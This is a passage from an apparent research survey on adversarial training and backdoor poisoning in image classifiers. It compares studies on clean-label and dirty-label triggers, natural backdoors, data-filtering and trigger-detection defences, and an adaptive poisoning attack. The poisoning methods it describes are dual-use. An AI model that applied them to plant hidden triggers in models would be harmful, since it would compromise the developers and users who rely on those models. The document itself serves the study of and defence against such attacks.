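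Recent multi-norm methods have made moderate gains. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised sub-networks and weights them according to the input. Its union accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly under all of the L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks.

| Dataset | MSD | ERMC | Robust CurveMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.21% | 15.86% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100 | 35.84% | 37.52% | 39.65% |

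MSD and ERMC are earlier multi-norm methods. The new method also improved clean accuracy, to 73.58% on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes. More than four out of five CIFAR-100 images are still misclassified under at least one of the three attacks.

Union accuracies are comparable only when the budgets are the same. *S2O* (2026), which adds a new regularization method to existing multi-norm training on CIFAR-10, reports results at two sets of budgets. Both allow L1 changes of up to 12, but one allows L-infinity changes of up to 2/255 and L2 changes of up to 0.5, while the other allows up to 8/255 and 1.5. A model could have a much higher union accuracy under the smaller budgets without being any more robust.

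### Attacks outside the training set

Training a classifier on several kinds of perturbation does not make it robust to every mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh tested models that had trained on two kinds of perturbation, but never on both combined, against an attacker who mixes them, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed L-infinity noise.

| Dataset | Perturbations | Accuracy when the attacker chooses one | Accuracy when the attacker mixes them |
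|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity, rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing two norms helped the attacker only a little. This agrees with their proof that, for a linear classifier, a mixture of two norm-limited attacks is no stronger than the better of the two. Rotating an image and then adding noise is more harmful, because the attacker can use the noise to target whatever the rotation has already weakened.

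Protection can also transfer to quite different kinds of attack. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model and measured how training on one attack changed robustness to others. The 21 attacks included norm-limited attacks as well as semantic attacks, which alter properties such as an image's colour or orientation.

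Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-limited ones. The changes across all pairs of attacks added up to a slight loss of robustness. Even when robustness improves, the gain may be too small to give useful protection. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, L-infinity training raised accuracy under rotations and shifts by only about 3 points.

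### Natural backdoors in models without poison

A patch attack can completely change a small region of the image, which is far more than the usual training budgets allow. Turning a 22 × 22 block of a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture from mid-grey to white is a change with an L2 norm of about 19, while researchers commonly train ImageNet models with L2 budgets of around 3.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched unpoisoned models for patches and other fixed image changes that behave like backdoor triggers. They call these natural backdoors. Like a planted trigger, each change makes the model assign the same target label to many images. Some work on images of any class, and others only on images of one chosen class.

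One study found 315 natural backdoors in 56 ordinarily trained models, including image and text classifiers. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made the model assign 93.82% of the validation images to the target class. To find such a patch, the attacker needs access to the model and a few sample images, but does not need to alter the training data.

Tao and colleagues then ran two of their searches on five adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, each with a different L2 training budget. At the smaller budgets, the search for patches consistently found triggers that had success rates above 70% and were no larger than those attackers plant through poisoning. At a budget of 5.0, it found only a patch above that size limit. That model's resistance to small patches came with lower clean accuracy, 56.13% compared with 75.80% for the ordinary network.

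The other search looked for triggers in feature space. It encodes an image as internal features, applies one fixed transformation to them and decodes the result into an image, which can alter the whole picture much as a photo filter does. The success rate was 20% on the model trained at a budget of 1.0, which had a clean accuracy of 70.43%, and 60% on the model trained at 3.0, so more robustness to norm-limited attacks did not mean more resistance to this kind of trigger.

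There is only one model at each budget, so the rise from 20% to 60% does not establish that stronger adversarial training makes natural backdoors worse. The search may have missed a better trigger for the model trained at 1.0, just as PGD can miss a perturbation. The 60% result is firmer evidence, because it comes from a trigger that worked on a model trained to resist perturbations of size 3.0.

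## Does adversarial training make a classifier easier to backdoor?

Adversarial training on poisoned data can make a weak backdoor attack far more successful. The clearest evidence comes from clean-label patch attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. One such attack succeeded on 4% of triggered images against an ordinary ImageNet classifier and on 65% against an adversarially trained one. Dirty-label patch attacks, in which the poisoned images are mislabeled, usually succeed with or without adversarial training, so it can hardly make them more effective. Gao, Wu and colleagues found other settings in which adversarial training suppresses a backdoor.

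### The main experiment

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on poisoned data, one with ordinary training and the other with PGD training. PGD training used ten steps and an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and five steps and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they started from a pretrained ResNet-50, so that experiment involved adversarial fine-tuning rather than adversarial training from scratch.

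Weng and colleagues put a patch in the bottom-right corner of randomly chosen images from the target class and left the labels unchanged. The patch measured 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. Turner and colleagues had strengthened their clean-label attack by running PGD on the poisoned images first, but Weng and colleagues left this step out so that it could not interfere with the adversarial training.

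The experiments used a large dose of poison, half of the target class on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 this is 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set. On ImageNet it is only 0.05% of the training set, because there are a thousand classes.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
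| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On MNIST and ImageNet, the patch attack rarely worked on ordinary networks but succeeded about two thirds of the time on adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10, it already worked fairly well under ordinary training and almost always succeeded under adversarial training. The lower clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks cannot explain these increases. If their errors were spread evenly across the classes, the CIFAR-10 attack would succeed only about 2% of the time.

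### Smaller doses and less visible triggers

One of the three reviewers for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that an attacker who controls half of a class is not very realistic, but accepted that the experiments with less poison support the same conclusion. In these experiments, Weng and colleagues also changed the size, position and type of the trigger. Each cell below gives the attack success rate after ordinary training, then after adversarial training.

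| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch and dose | 17.2% → 67.2% | 64.1% → 99.9% | 3.9% → 65.4% |
| One fifth of the dose | 8.4% → 52.6% | 15.2% → 88.9% | 0.6% → 20.8% |
| Smallest patch | 12.2% → 57.0% | 31.1% → 69.8% | 3.7% → 18.2% |
| Patch in a random corner | 4.6% → 59.9% | 31.4% → 95.1% | 3.4% → 63.5% |
| Watermark | 17.7% → 84.9% | 84.2% → 90.9% | 13.4% → 46.8% |
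| Blue channel set to zero in a small region | Not applicable | 33.5% → 72.4% | 1.1% → 16.4% |

The smallest patch was a single pixel on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 7 × 7 pixels on ImageNet. Adversarial training increased the success rate in every case, although three of the changes left the ImageNet attack's success rate at only 16% to 21%.

The CIFAR-10 result is more worrying when fewer images are poisoned. With 500 poisoned images, a tenth of the target class, the attack succeeded on 15.2% of triggered images after ordinary training and on 88.9% after adversarial training. A developer who tested this attack only on an ordinarily trained network might conclude that the poison was nearly harmless.

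### Other ways of making a network robust

The effect occurs with more than one form of adversarial training. In the table of CIFAR-10 results, "ordinary" means the matching network without robust training.

| Method | Robust accuracy | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 48.9% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 48.3% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| PGD, twice as many filters per layer | 50.4% | 52.6% | 99.8% |
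| FGSM | 65.1% (under FGSM) | 64.1% | 83.7% |
| TRADES | 54.3% | 27.5% | 98.8% |
| IBP, one tenth of the dose | 35.7% | 81.8% | 100% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 13.2% | 45.3% | 99.3% |

Interval bound propagation (IBP) trains a network using guaranteed bounds on how far a perturbation can move its outputs, so it does not depend on PGD finding good perturbations. IBP also made the backdoor attack more successful on MNIST, raising its success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10, the IBP network's clean accuracy was only 50.8%, so few developers would want to use it.

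In the paper's supplement, Weng and colleagues report that FGSM training raised the success rate of backdoor attacks on ImageNet from 3.9% to 18.8%, while PGD training with an L2 budget raised it to 54.1%. FGSM training may have had a smaller effect because it produced weaker robustness, since it can leave a network open to PGD attacks.

Backdoor success rates for the ordinary networks in the table range from 27.5% to 81.8%, even though most were trained with the same amount of poisoned data, so the details of the network and its training evidently matter a great deal when the attack is weak. On CIFAR-10, adding denoising layers, which smooth a network's internal features, raised the success rate to 99.6% without any adversarial training, while robust accuracy stayed at 0%. On MNIST, the same layers reduced the success rate to 9.6%, and adversarial training then raised it to only 20.8%.

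Another reviewer asked whether a partly robust network would be partly vulnerable. On MNIST, Weng and colleagues found that training with a budget of 0.15 raised the attack's success rate from 17.2% to 37.7%, and a budget of 0.3 raised it to 67.2%. The CIFAR-10 results were not very informative, because training with a budget of only 4/255 already gave the attack a success rate of 99.3%.

The input-gradient penalty gives a finer scale. It adds a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the gradient at the input, so that small changes to an image affect the output less.

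| Penalty strength | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 45.3% |
| 0.005 | 0.7% | 80.2% |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 88.9% |
| 0.035 | 13.2% | 99.3% |

Most of the increase in backdoor attack success came before the network had gained any useful robustness to PGD. These results and those for the denoising layers suggest that a method that changes which features a network learns can strengthen a backdoor even when it offers almost no protection against PGD. This is hard to describe as a simple trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

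The reviewer who asked about partly robust networks also questioned whether five or ten PGD steps were enough to measure robustness. Increasing the attack to 200 steps lowered robust accuracy from 93% to 92% on MNIST and from 45% to 39% on CIFAR-10. The shorter attacks somewhat overstated the CIFAR-10 network's robustness, but it was still much more robust than an ordinary network.

### Why a robust network might rely on the trigger

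Weng and colleagues explain the effect with the robust features described earlier. A network that can no longer use fragile patterns has to rely more on the robust ones, and a patch trigger is one of these. It has high contrast, looks the same in every poisoned image, and appears only in images with the target label.

A simplified calculation shows how this could affect training. Suppose a network gives the target class a score of s = u + vt. Here u comes from the rest of the image, t is the visibility of the trigger (1 when fully visible and 0 when absent), and v is the weight that the network gives the trigger. If p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the probability of the image's assigned label, the loss is −ln p, and one step of gradient descent raises v in proportion to

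$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = (1-p)\,t$$

For example, a network might recognise birds but not yet use the trigger. In ordinary training on a correctly labelled bird image with the trigger in the corner, p might be 0.99, so the push on v is only 0.01. A PGD attack on the same image might lower p to 0.6. With a budget of 8/255, the attack can weaken a black-and-white trigger patch by only about 3%, so the push is (1 − 0.6) × 0.97 = 0.39, nearly forty times as large.

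In a dirty-label attack, by contrast, a picture of a frog might carry the label "bird". Its genuine features then point to "frog", so p might be 0.01 under either kind of training. The push on v is then 0.99 in ordinary training and 0.96 in adversarial training. These probabilities are invented, but they suggest why adversarial training could greatly help a clean-label attack and make little difference to a dirty-label one.

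The PGD step in Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack similarly obscures an image's genuine features. Adversarial training does this at every training step, so the attacker no longer needs to. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) also describes genuine features and triggers as competing, so that learning one hinders learning the other.

Saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a prediction, give some support to this account. Weng and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network's maps followed features recognisable to people more closely than the ordinary network's did. Less directly, their supplement reports that the adversarially trained ImageNet network recognised only 38% of clean images from the poisoned class, compared with 55.5% of all clean images. It may have learned the trigger at the expense of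 the class's real features, though the class may simply have been difficult.

The blue-channel trigger seems to be a problem for the explanation. It removes the blue from a few pixels, which is hard to see, and Weng and colleagues describe it as a non-robust feature. Yet adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%.

But a trigger that is hard to see can also be hard for an attack to reverse. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature robust if it still predicts the label after the allowed perturbation, whether or not people notice it. Suppose the blue values in a corner are normally around 100 on the scale from 0 to 255. The trigger sets them to 0, and an attack with a budget of 8 can raise them only to 8, so images with and without the trigger remain easy to tell apart. By this definition the trigger is robust, except in images whose corners already contain little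 blue. The result therefore counts against the idea that robust networks use only features that people would recognise, but it is compatible with their using whatever features survive the perturbation.

The reviewers were not satisfied with the explanation. One said it rested on a single example image and asked for a formal analysis, even if only of linear models. The gradient-penalty experiment did not change this reviewer's mind, because it added another measurement without explaining the cause. A second reviewer agreed that the source of the effect needed more work. The third thought the effect was clearly real but lowered the paper's score for the same reason.

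*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in regularised linear models whose number of features grows in proportion to the number of training examples. It proves that, for a fixed test trigger, strengthening the trigger in the training data helps the attacker only up to a point, after which the attack becomes less successful. A trigger that is easier to learn therefore does not always produce a stronger backdoor, but this result does not explain how PGD training affects backdoors.

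### Poison with wrong labels

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites Weng and colleagues' result, among others, as evidence of a general trade-off between adversarial robustness and resistance to backdoors. But nearly all of their comparisons used clean-label poison. When a reviewer asked about dirty-label attacks, they replied, without giving figures, that these succeeded at similar rates under ordinary and adversarial training.

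Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2020) give such figures for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST in *Towards Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Robust Machine Learning Models*. They relabelled every poisoned image as class seven and trained with an L2 budget of 0.5. Two of their triggers were visible. One was a small square, and the other was a pair of smaller squares in opposite corners. For these they poisoned 1% of the training images. The other two triggers were faint patterns across the whole image, one fixed and the other an adversarial perturbation computed from a model. For these they poisoned 30% of the images. The arrows again run from ordinary to adversarial training.

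| Trigger | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 100% → 100% | 97.5% → 96.3% | 99.1% → 82.6% |
| Two squares | 100% → 100% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 100% → 99.9% |
| Faint, fixed | 38.6% → 37.5% | 43.5% → 33.3% | 99.0% → 21.1% |
| Faint, adversarial | 25.3% → 59.9% | 54.6% → 61.0% | 53.0% → 22.7% |

Backdoor attacks had an average success rate of 75.9% on ordinary models and 67.8% on adversarially trained ones. Soremekun and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes models somewhat less susceptible to backdoors, whatever the type of trigger. But most of the difference comes from one combination, the faint fixed trigger on CIFAR-10. Without it, the averages are 73.8% and 72.1%. On two of the three datasets, the adversarial trigger was more successful against adversarially trained models than against ordinary ones.

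Visible triggers with wrong labels worked almost perfectly under both kinds of training in most cases, as the calculation above suggests. On CIFAR-10, however, adversarial training reduced the success rate of the single square by about 17 points and nearly disabled the faint fixed trigger, whose success rate fell to 21.1%. A model without a backdoor would score about 10% on this measure, because Soremekun and colleagues also counted test images that already belonged to class seven.

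The effect varied in a few other experiments with different triggers. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports that PGD training reduced the success rate of an X-shaped trigger on MNIST from 100% to at most 5%. By contrast, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested Grond, an attack whose trigger is a special kind of adversarial perturbation, and found that adversarial training did not reduce its success rate on any of three CIFAR-10 architectures.

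### Filtering the training data

Some defences try to find and remove poisoned images before the final training run. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both start by training a network on all the data and recording its internal activations for each image. The spectral method removes the images whose activations are furthest from their class average. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and removes the group that looks suspicious.

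Weng and colleagues tested both defences in ways that favoured the defender. For spectral signatures, they assumed that the defender knew the target class and the number of poisoned images, and removed that many. For activation clustering, they removed whichever group contained more poison. The table shows the percentage of removed CIFAR-10 images that contained the trigger.

| Share of training set poisoned | Spectral, dirty labels and ordinary training | Spectral, clean labels and adversarial training | Clustering, dirty labels and ordinary training | Clustering, clean labels and adversarial training |
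|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 48.2% |
| 1% | 24.4% | 10.6% | 100% | 9.6% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.0% |

In the clean-label attack, these doses amount to 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class. If a defender removed images from that class at random, the same percentages of the removed images would, on average, contain the trigger. The two defences therefore did no better than chance against the clean-label attack on the adversarially trained network.

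It is unclear whether adversarial training was responsible. The comparison changes both the labels and the training method, and clean-label poison may be harder to find in any network. A frog relabelled as a bird stands out among birds because it has the features of a frog, whereas a bird with a small patch is still a typical bird in most respects. To separate the two causes, Weng and colleagues would have needed to test clean-label poison on an ordinary network and dirty-label poison on an adversarially trained one.

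Even without adversarial training, a low poisoning rate could also defeat the defences. At a rate of 0.5%, dirty-label poison makes up about 5% of the enlarged target class. Under ordinary training, clustering did only slightly better than random removal, and the spectral method did worse.

Removing most of the poisoned images did not always stop the attack. In Weng and colleagues' test of dirty-label poison at a 5% poisoning rate, the spectral method removed 81.6% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, but the attack still succeeded 98.9% of the time after retraining. The remaining images, about 460, were evidently enough to implant the backdoor.

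On ImageNet, activation clustering seemed to work better against the clean-label attack, reducing its success from 65.4% to 11.9%. But only 47.8% of the images it removed contained the trigger, and it discarded so much of the target class that the retrained network recognised just 8% of that class's clean images, down from 38%. The network now rarely predicted the target label, which also made the backdoor less effective.

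Weng and colleagues first described their attack as "breaking" these defences. Two reviewers objected, because breaking a defence normally means finding a way around it under the conditions it was designed for. Here the attacker had not adapted to the defence, and the defender had changed the training method. Weng and colleagues agreed to say only that the defences may not apply to adversarially trained networks.

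### Looking for a trigger in the trained model

*Neural Cleanse* (2019) examines the finished model for backdoors. For each class, it searches for a small change that makes the model assign that label to many different images. A class with a backdoor should need an unusually small change, because the trigger provides a shortcut to its label. To mitigate the backdoor, the defender adds this change, as a reconstruction of the trigger, to images without the target label and fine-tunes the model on them, so that it stops associating the trigger with the target class.

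Weng and colleagues found that backdoor mitigation worked better on their adversarially trained networks, especially when the trigger was a complex watermark. The table gives attack success before and after mitigation.

| Dataset and trigger | Dirty labels and ordinary training | Clean labels and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 100% → 0.1% | 99.9% → 0% |
| CIFAR-10, complex watermark | 99.7% → 39.3% | 92.7% → 1.2% |
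| ImageNet, patch | 98.1% → 2.3% | 65.4% → 1.1% |
| ImageNet, complex watermark | 96.3% → 39.8% | 49.7% → 4.0% |

Neural Cleanse reconstructed the watermark more faithfully from the adversarially trained ImageNet network than from the ordinary one, which may be why the fine-tuning was more effective. Weng and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training with Neural Cleanse as a quick way to get both kinds of robustness. The evidence has the same weakness as their tests of data filtering, because the networks differed in the labels of their poisoned images as well as in their training. A clean-label backdoor might be easier to remove, particularly on ImageNet, where it was already weaker.

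Soremekun and colleagues had less success with Neural Cleanse, which they tested on two CIFAR-10 models poisoned with a dirty-label square trigger. It identified the poisoned class in the ordinary model but missed it in the adversarially trained one under all 14 settings they tried. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger for each class and flags the class if the trigger's size is unusual enough to give an anomaly index above 2. In the adversarially trained model, the index for the poisoned class never rose above 1.83.

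Their explanation is that adversarial training removes the contrast that detection depends on. Detection involves searching for small changes that alter the label, and a robust model is trained to resist small changes. But the two sets of results may be compatible, because Soremekun and colleagues tested whether Neural Cleanse could identify the poisoned class, while Weng and colleagues measured how well the backdoor could be removed. A reconstructed trigger might be good enough for fine-tuning even if its size does not stand out from those of the triggers for other classes. However, a defender who cannot identify the target class may not know which reconstructed trigger to use. The two studies also used different labels, doses and training norms, and the failed detection involved only one adversarially trained model.

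Soremekun and colleagues therefore designed AEGIS, a backdoor detector for adversarially trained models. It relies on PGD being able to turn an image into a recognisable picture of another class when the model is robust and the budget is very large. For each class, AEGIS starts with 500 random training images and changes them until the model strongly favours that class. The results should look like exaggerated members of the class, but if the class has a backdoor, some should show the trigger instead.

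AEGIS then compares the model's internal features for these generated images and for real training images of the class. It maps the features with t-SNE, which places similar items close together, and counts the clusters. A clean class should have two, one for the real images and one for the generated images. A third cluster suggests that the model has learned two patterns for the same label, so AEGIS flags the class.

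AEGIS flagged 11 of 12 backdoored models and none of the three clean ones. It missed the MNIST model with the faint fixed trigger, and it flagged one of the 11 because of the wrong class, without identifying the actual target. Among the models with faint triggers, it wrongly flagged about 11% of the classes that the attacker had not targeted. When Soremekun and colleagues repeated the test five times on each of the six models with visible triggers, AEGIS found the backdoor in 27 of 30 runs.

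AEGIS did not detect a backdoor in an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, so it is useful only after adversarial training. It also needs access to the model's internals and to clean training images, and a developer who unknowingly collected poisoned data may not have clean images. Soremekun and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about AEGIS could train a model to give triggered images the same internal features as clean ones. A class that naturally contains several kinds of image, such as "not a dog", could also form extra clusters, and AEGIS might then flag a model that has no backdoor.

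## When does adversarial training suppress a backdoor instead?

Adversarial training can suppress a backdoor when its perturbations disrupt the trigger and only a small share of the training data is poisoned. On CIFAR-10, Gao, Wu and colleagues reduced the success of a patch attack from 100% to 3% by training on slightly distorted images. L-infinity training was almost as effective against a faint trigger covering the whole image. Training on both kinds of perturbation lowered the average success of seven attacks to 2.4%, but also reduced clean accuracy by about 13 points. These results directly conflict with those of Weng and colleagues in one case. At an L-infinity training budget of 16/255, a clean-label patch attack almost never worked in one study and always worked in the other.

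### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on poisoned CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 data, for 100 epochs each. They compared four kinds of adversarial training:

- L-infinity training, with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255.
- L2 training, with budgets from 64/255 to 512/255, or about 0.25 to 2.
- Spatial training, which moves pixels instead of changing their values. Its budget, from 0.025 to 0.1, limits how far the transformation may depart from one that leaves every pixel in place. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, as they do in common software, 0.025 is 0.4 of a pixel.
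- Perceptual training, which limits how much the perturbation changes a network's internal activations, as a stand-in for what a person would notice. Budgets ran from 0.1 to 0.5.

Two of the four attacks used clean-label patches and poisoned 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which is 5% of the target class. One used a plain 3 × 3 checkerboard, and the other was Turner and colleagues' attack with a trigger in all four corners. The other two attacks, the blended Hello Kitty picture and the WaNet warp, used dirty labels and poisoned 5% of the training set.

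| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label checkerboard | Ordinary | 94.82% | 100% |
| Clean-label checkerboard | L-infinity, 12/255 | About 80% | 100% |
| Clean-label checkerboard | L-infinity, 16/255 | About 70% | Near 0% |
| Clean-label checkerboard | Spatial, 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
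| Blended Hello Kitty | L-infinity, 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |

L-infinity training stopped the checkerboard trigger only at a perturbation budget that lowered clean accuracy by about 25 points. Spatial training stopped it with a loss of less than 11 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving the pixels breaks up the patch. However, spatial training did little against the blended-picture trigger, which still succeeded about 80% of the time.

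Gao and colleagues also describe patch attacks as becoming more successful as the L-infinity budget grew to 12/255, in agreement with Weng and colleagues. But the checkerboard patch already succeeded every time on an ordinary network, so adversarial training could not have raised its success rate in this test.

In the journal version (2023), Gao and colleagues added two attacks. The Trojan attack uses a patch designed to activate particular neurons, and spatial training suppressed it too. The other attack adds faint sinusoidal stripes to the whole image. Spatial training could not remove that backdoor. L-infinity training needed a budget of 12/255 to remove it, which left clean accuracy at about 78%. WaNet was the weakest of the six attacks, since both spatial and norm-limited training easily defeated it.

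They also varied the strength of the attacks. Spatial adversarial training with a small budget of 0.025 or 0.05 worked against clean-label patches at several poisoning rates. Dirty-label patches required a budget of 0.075, and even that failed when the attacker poisoned 10% of the training set. Gao and colleagues argue that few attackers could control that much data. L-infinity training at 8/255 nearly eliminated the blended-trigger backdoor at opacities up to 0.15 and greatly weakened it at 0.2.

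Patches and whole-image triggers differed in the same way on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The ImageNet test used dirty-label patches because clean-label patches succeeded less than 20% of the time.

### Would random noise do as well?

To avoid most of the extra computation that adversarial training requires, Gao and colleagues trained networks on randomly altered images instead. They used random spatial changes against the checkerboard trigger and Gaussian pixel noise against the blended trigger. In the table, σ is the strength of the random change.

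| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Spatial adversarial, 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Checkerboard | Random, σ = 0.1 | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Checkerboard | Random, σ = 0.15 | 80.49% | 9.89% |
| Blended | L-infinity adversarial, 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blended | Random, σ = 0.1 | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Blended | Random, σ = 0.2 | 79.38% | 12.53% |

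At about the same clean accuracy, adversarial training suppressed both backdoors far better than random changes did. Strong random changes still weakened both backdoors considerably. A developer who could accept losing another 4 points of accuracy could use such changes to reduce the checkerboard's success to about 10% without running any attack during training.

Gaussian noise has no fixed limit, so its strength is hard to compare with an L-infinity budget. In the journal version, Gao and colleagues instead moved every pixel value up or down at random by exactly ε. Training with random changes of 16/255 gave about the same clean accuracy as adversarial training at 4/255, roughly 87%. However, the blended attack succeeded 30.96% of the time after training with random changes, compared with less than 5% after adversarial training, so the direction of the perturbation evidently matters as well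 as its size.

Two common forms of data augmentation, mixup and cutmix, did less well. Mixup averages pairs of images and their labels, and cutmix pastes part of one image into another. Both weakened clean-label patch attacks but did little against dirty-label ones.

Gao and colleagues mixed adversarial and random perturbations, giving weight β to the adversarial one and 1 − β to the random one. With β = 0.9, clean accuracy rose by 1 or 2 points and attack success hardly changed. With β = 0.6, the defence failed in most cases.

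### Composite adversarial training

A developer does not know which trigger an attacker has chosen. Gao and colleagues therefore combined spatial and L-infinity perturbations in a method they call composite adversarial training. For each image x with label y, the program first finds the most harmful spatial change and then the most harmful pixel change to the result:

$$x' = T(x, w^*), \qquad w^* = \arg\max_{\|w-\gamma\|_\infty \le \epsilon_s} L(\theta, T(x,w), y)$$

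$$x'' = x' + \delta^*, \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_l} L(\theta, x'+\delta, y)$$

T moves the pixels according to the parameters w, and γ is the value of w that leaves them in place. ε_s limits the spatial change, and ε_l limits the change in pixel values. The network then trains on x″ with the original label.

In the first version, Gao and colleagues used small budgets of 0.025 and 2/255. They tested seven attacks, including three dirty-label patches at a 1% poisoning rate, and compared the method with four other defences. Fine-pruning removes neurons from a finished network, and neural attention distillation fine-tunes it with a second network as a guide. Both need clean images. DPSGD clips the gradients during training and adds noise to them. Anti-backdoor learning tries to identify poisoned images early in training and then makes the network unlearn them.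 Each table cell gives average clean accuracy, then average attack success rate.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.41%, 97.24% | 75.89%, 97.85% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.17%, 79.00% | 60.29%, 43.90% |
| Neural attention distillation | 88.20%, 7.77% | 61.80%, 20.80% |
| DPSGD | 70.74%, 75.51% | 23.24%, 48.00% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 80.48%, 61.16% | 64.32%, 45.09% |
| Composite adversarial training | 81.60%, 2.44% | 56.18%, 5.46% |

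Composite training had the lowest average attack success rate on both datasets, and no attack on CIFAR-10 exceeded 5.5%. However, it reduced clean accuracy by 12.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 19.7 on CIFAR-100. For a developer who has some clean images, neural attention distillation may be the better choice on CIFAR-10, since it kept nearly 7 points more clean accuracy and still held average attack success below 8%. On CIFAR-100, a blended trigger made of random noise succeeded 22.88% of the time against composite training, while fine-pruning and anti-backdoor learning both reduced its success rate to below 1%.

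Both parts of the combination were necessary. L-infinity perturbations alone did not stop the checkerboard trigger, and spatial perturbations alone did not stop the blended trigger. Replacing the L-infinity part with L2 or perceptual perturbations worked about as well, but combining L-infinity with perceptual perturbations left the patch attacks effective.

The journal version uses budgets of 0.05 and 4/255 with β = 0.8. It reduced the success rate of every attack on CIFAR-10 except the sinusoidal stripes to below 10%. When Gao and colleagues raised the poisoning rate of the patch attack to 5% or 10%, composite training greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

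Gao and colleagues measured clean accuracy and attack success, but not robust accuracy. An L-infinity budget of 2/255 is a quarter of the usual value for CIFAR-10, so a network trained with it may be much less robust to PGD attacks than one trained at 8/255.

### An attack designed for adversarial training

An attacker who expects adversarial training could design the poison to withstand it. Gao and colleagues simulated this with an attack in which the trigger never appears in the training images. The attacker perturbs 1% of the training images, all from the target class, and keeps their labels. The attacker chooses the perturbations so that a parameter update on these images points in nearly the same direction as an update on triggered images with the target label. To imitate the defender, the attacker also adversarially retrains a substitute network several times while adjusting the poison.

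| Largest change to a poisoned image | Success, ordinary training | Success, L-infinity training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.66% | 2.79% |
| 8/255 | 25.10% | 2.67% |
| 16/255 | 48.68% | 2.49% |

The attack failed against adversarial training even when the attacker could change images by twice the training budget. This is weak evidence of security, because the attack reached only 49% against an ordinary network. Gao and colleagues suspect that it failed because the optimization problem is difficult, so a better search might succeed.

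The test also used L-infinity training, against which the much simpler plain checkerboard still succeeded every time at a budget of 12/255. Testing an adaptive attack against composite training would be more informative, because no similarly simple attack is known to work there at low poisoning rates.

### Two opposite results at the same budget

Gao and colleagues call Weng and colleagues' findings incomplete because the study ignored the effect of the perturbation budget. But Weng and colleagues' supplement includes a CIFAR-10 network trained at 16/255, and the backdoor worked perfectly. On ImageNet, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 with ten PGD steps lowered attack success only from 72.1% to 70.2%. The two groups' CIFAR-10 experiments differed in several other ways.

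| Clean-label patch on CIFAR-10 | Gao and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-32 |
| Poisoned share of the training set | 0.5% | 5% |
| Poisoned share of the target class | 5% | 50% |
| Attack success, ordinary training | 100% | 64.1% |
| Attack success, training at 16/255 | Near 0% | 100% |
| Clean accuracy, training at 16/255 | About 70% | 62.8% |

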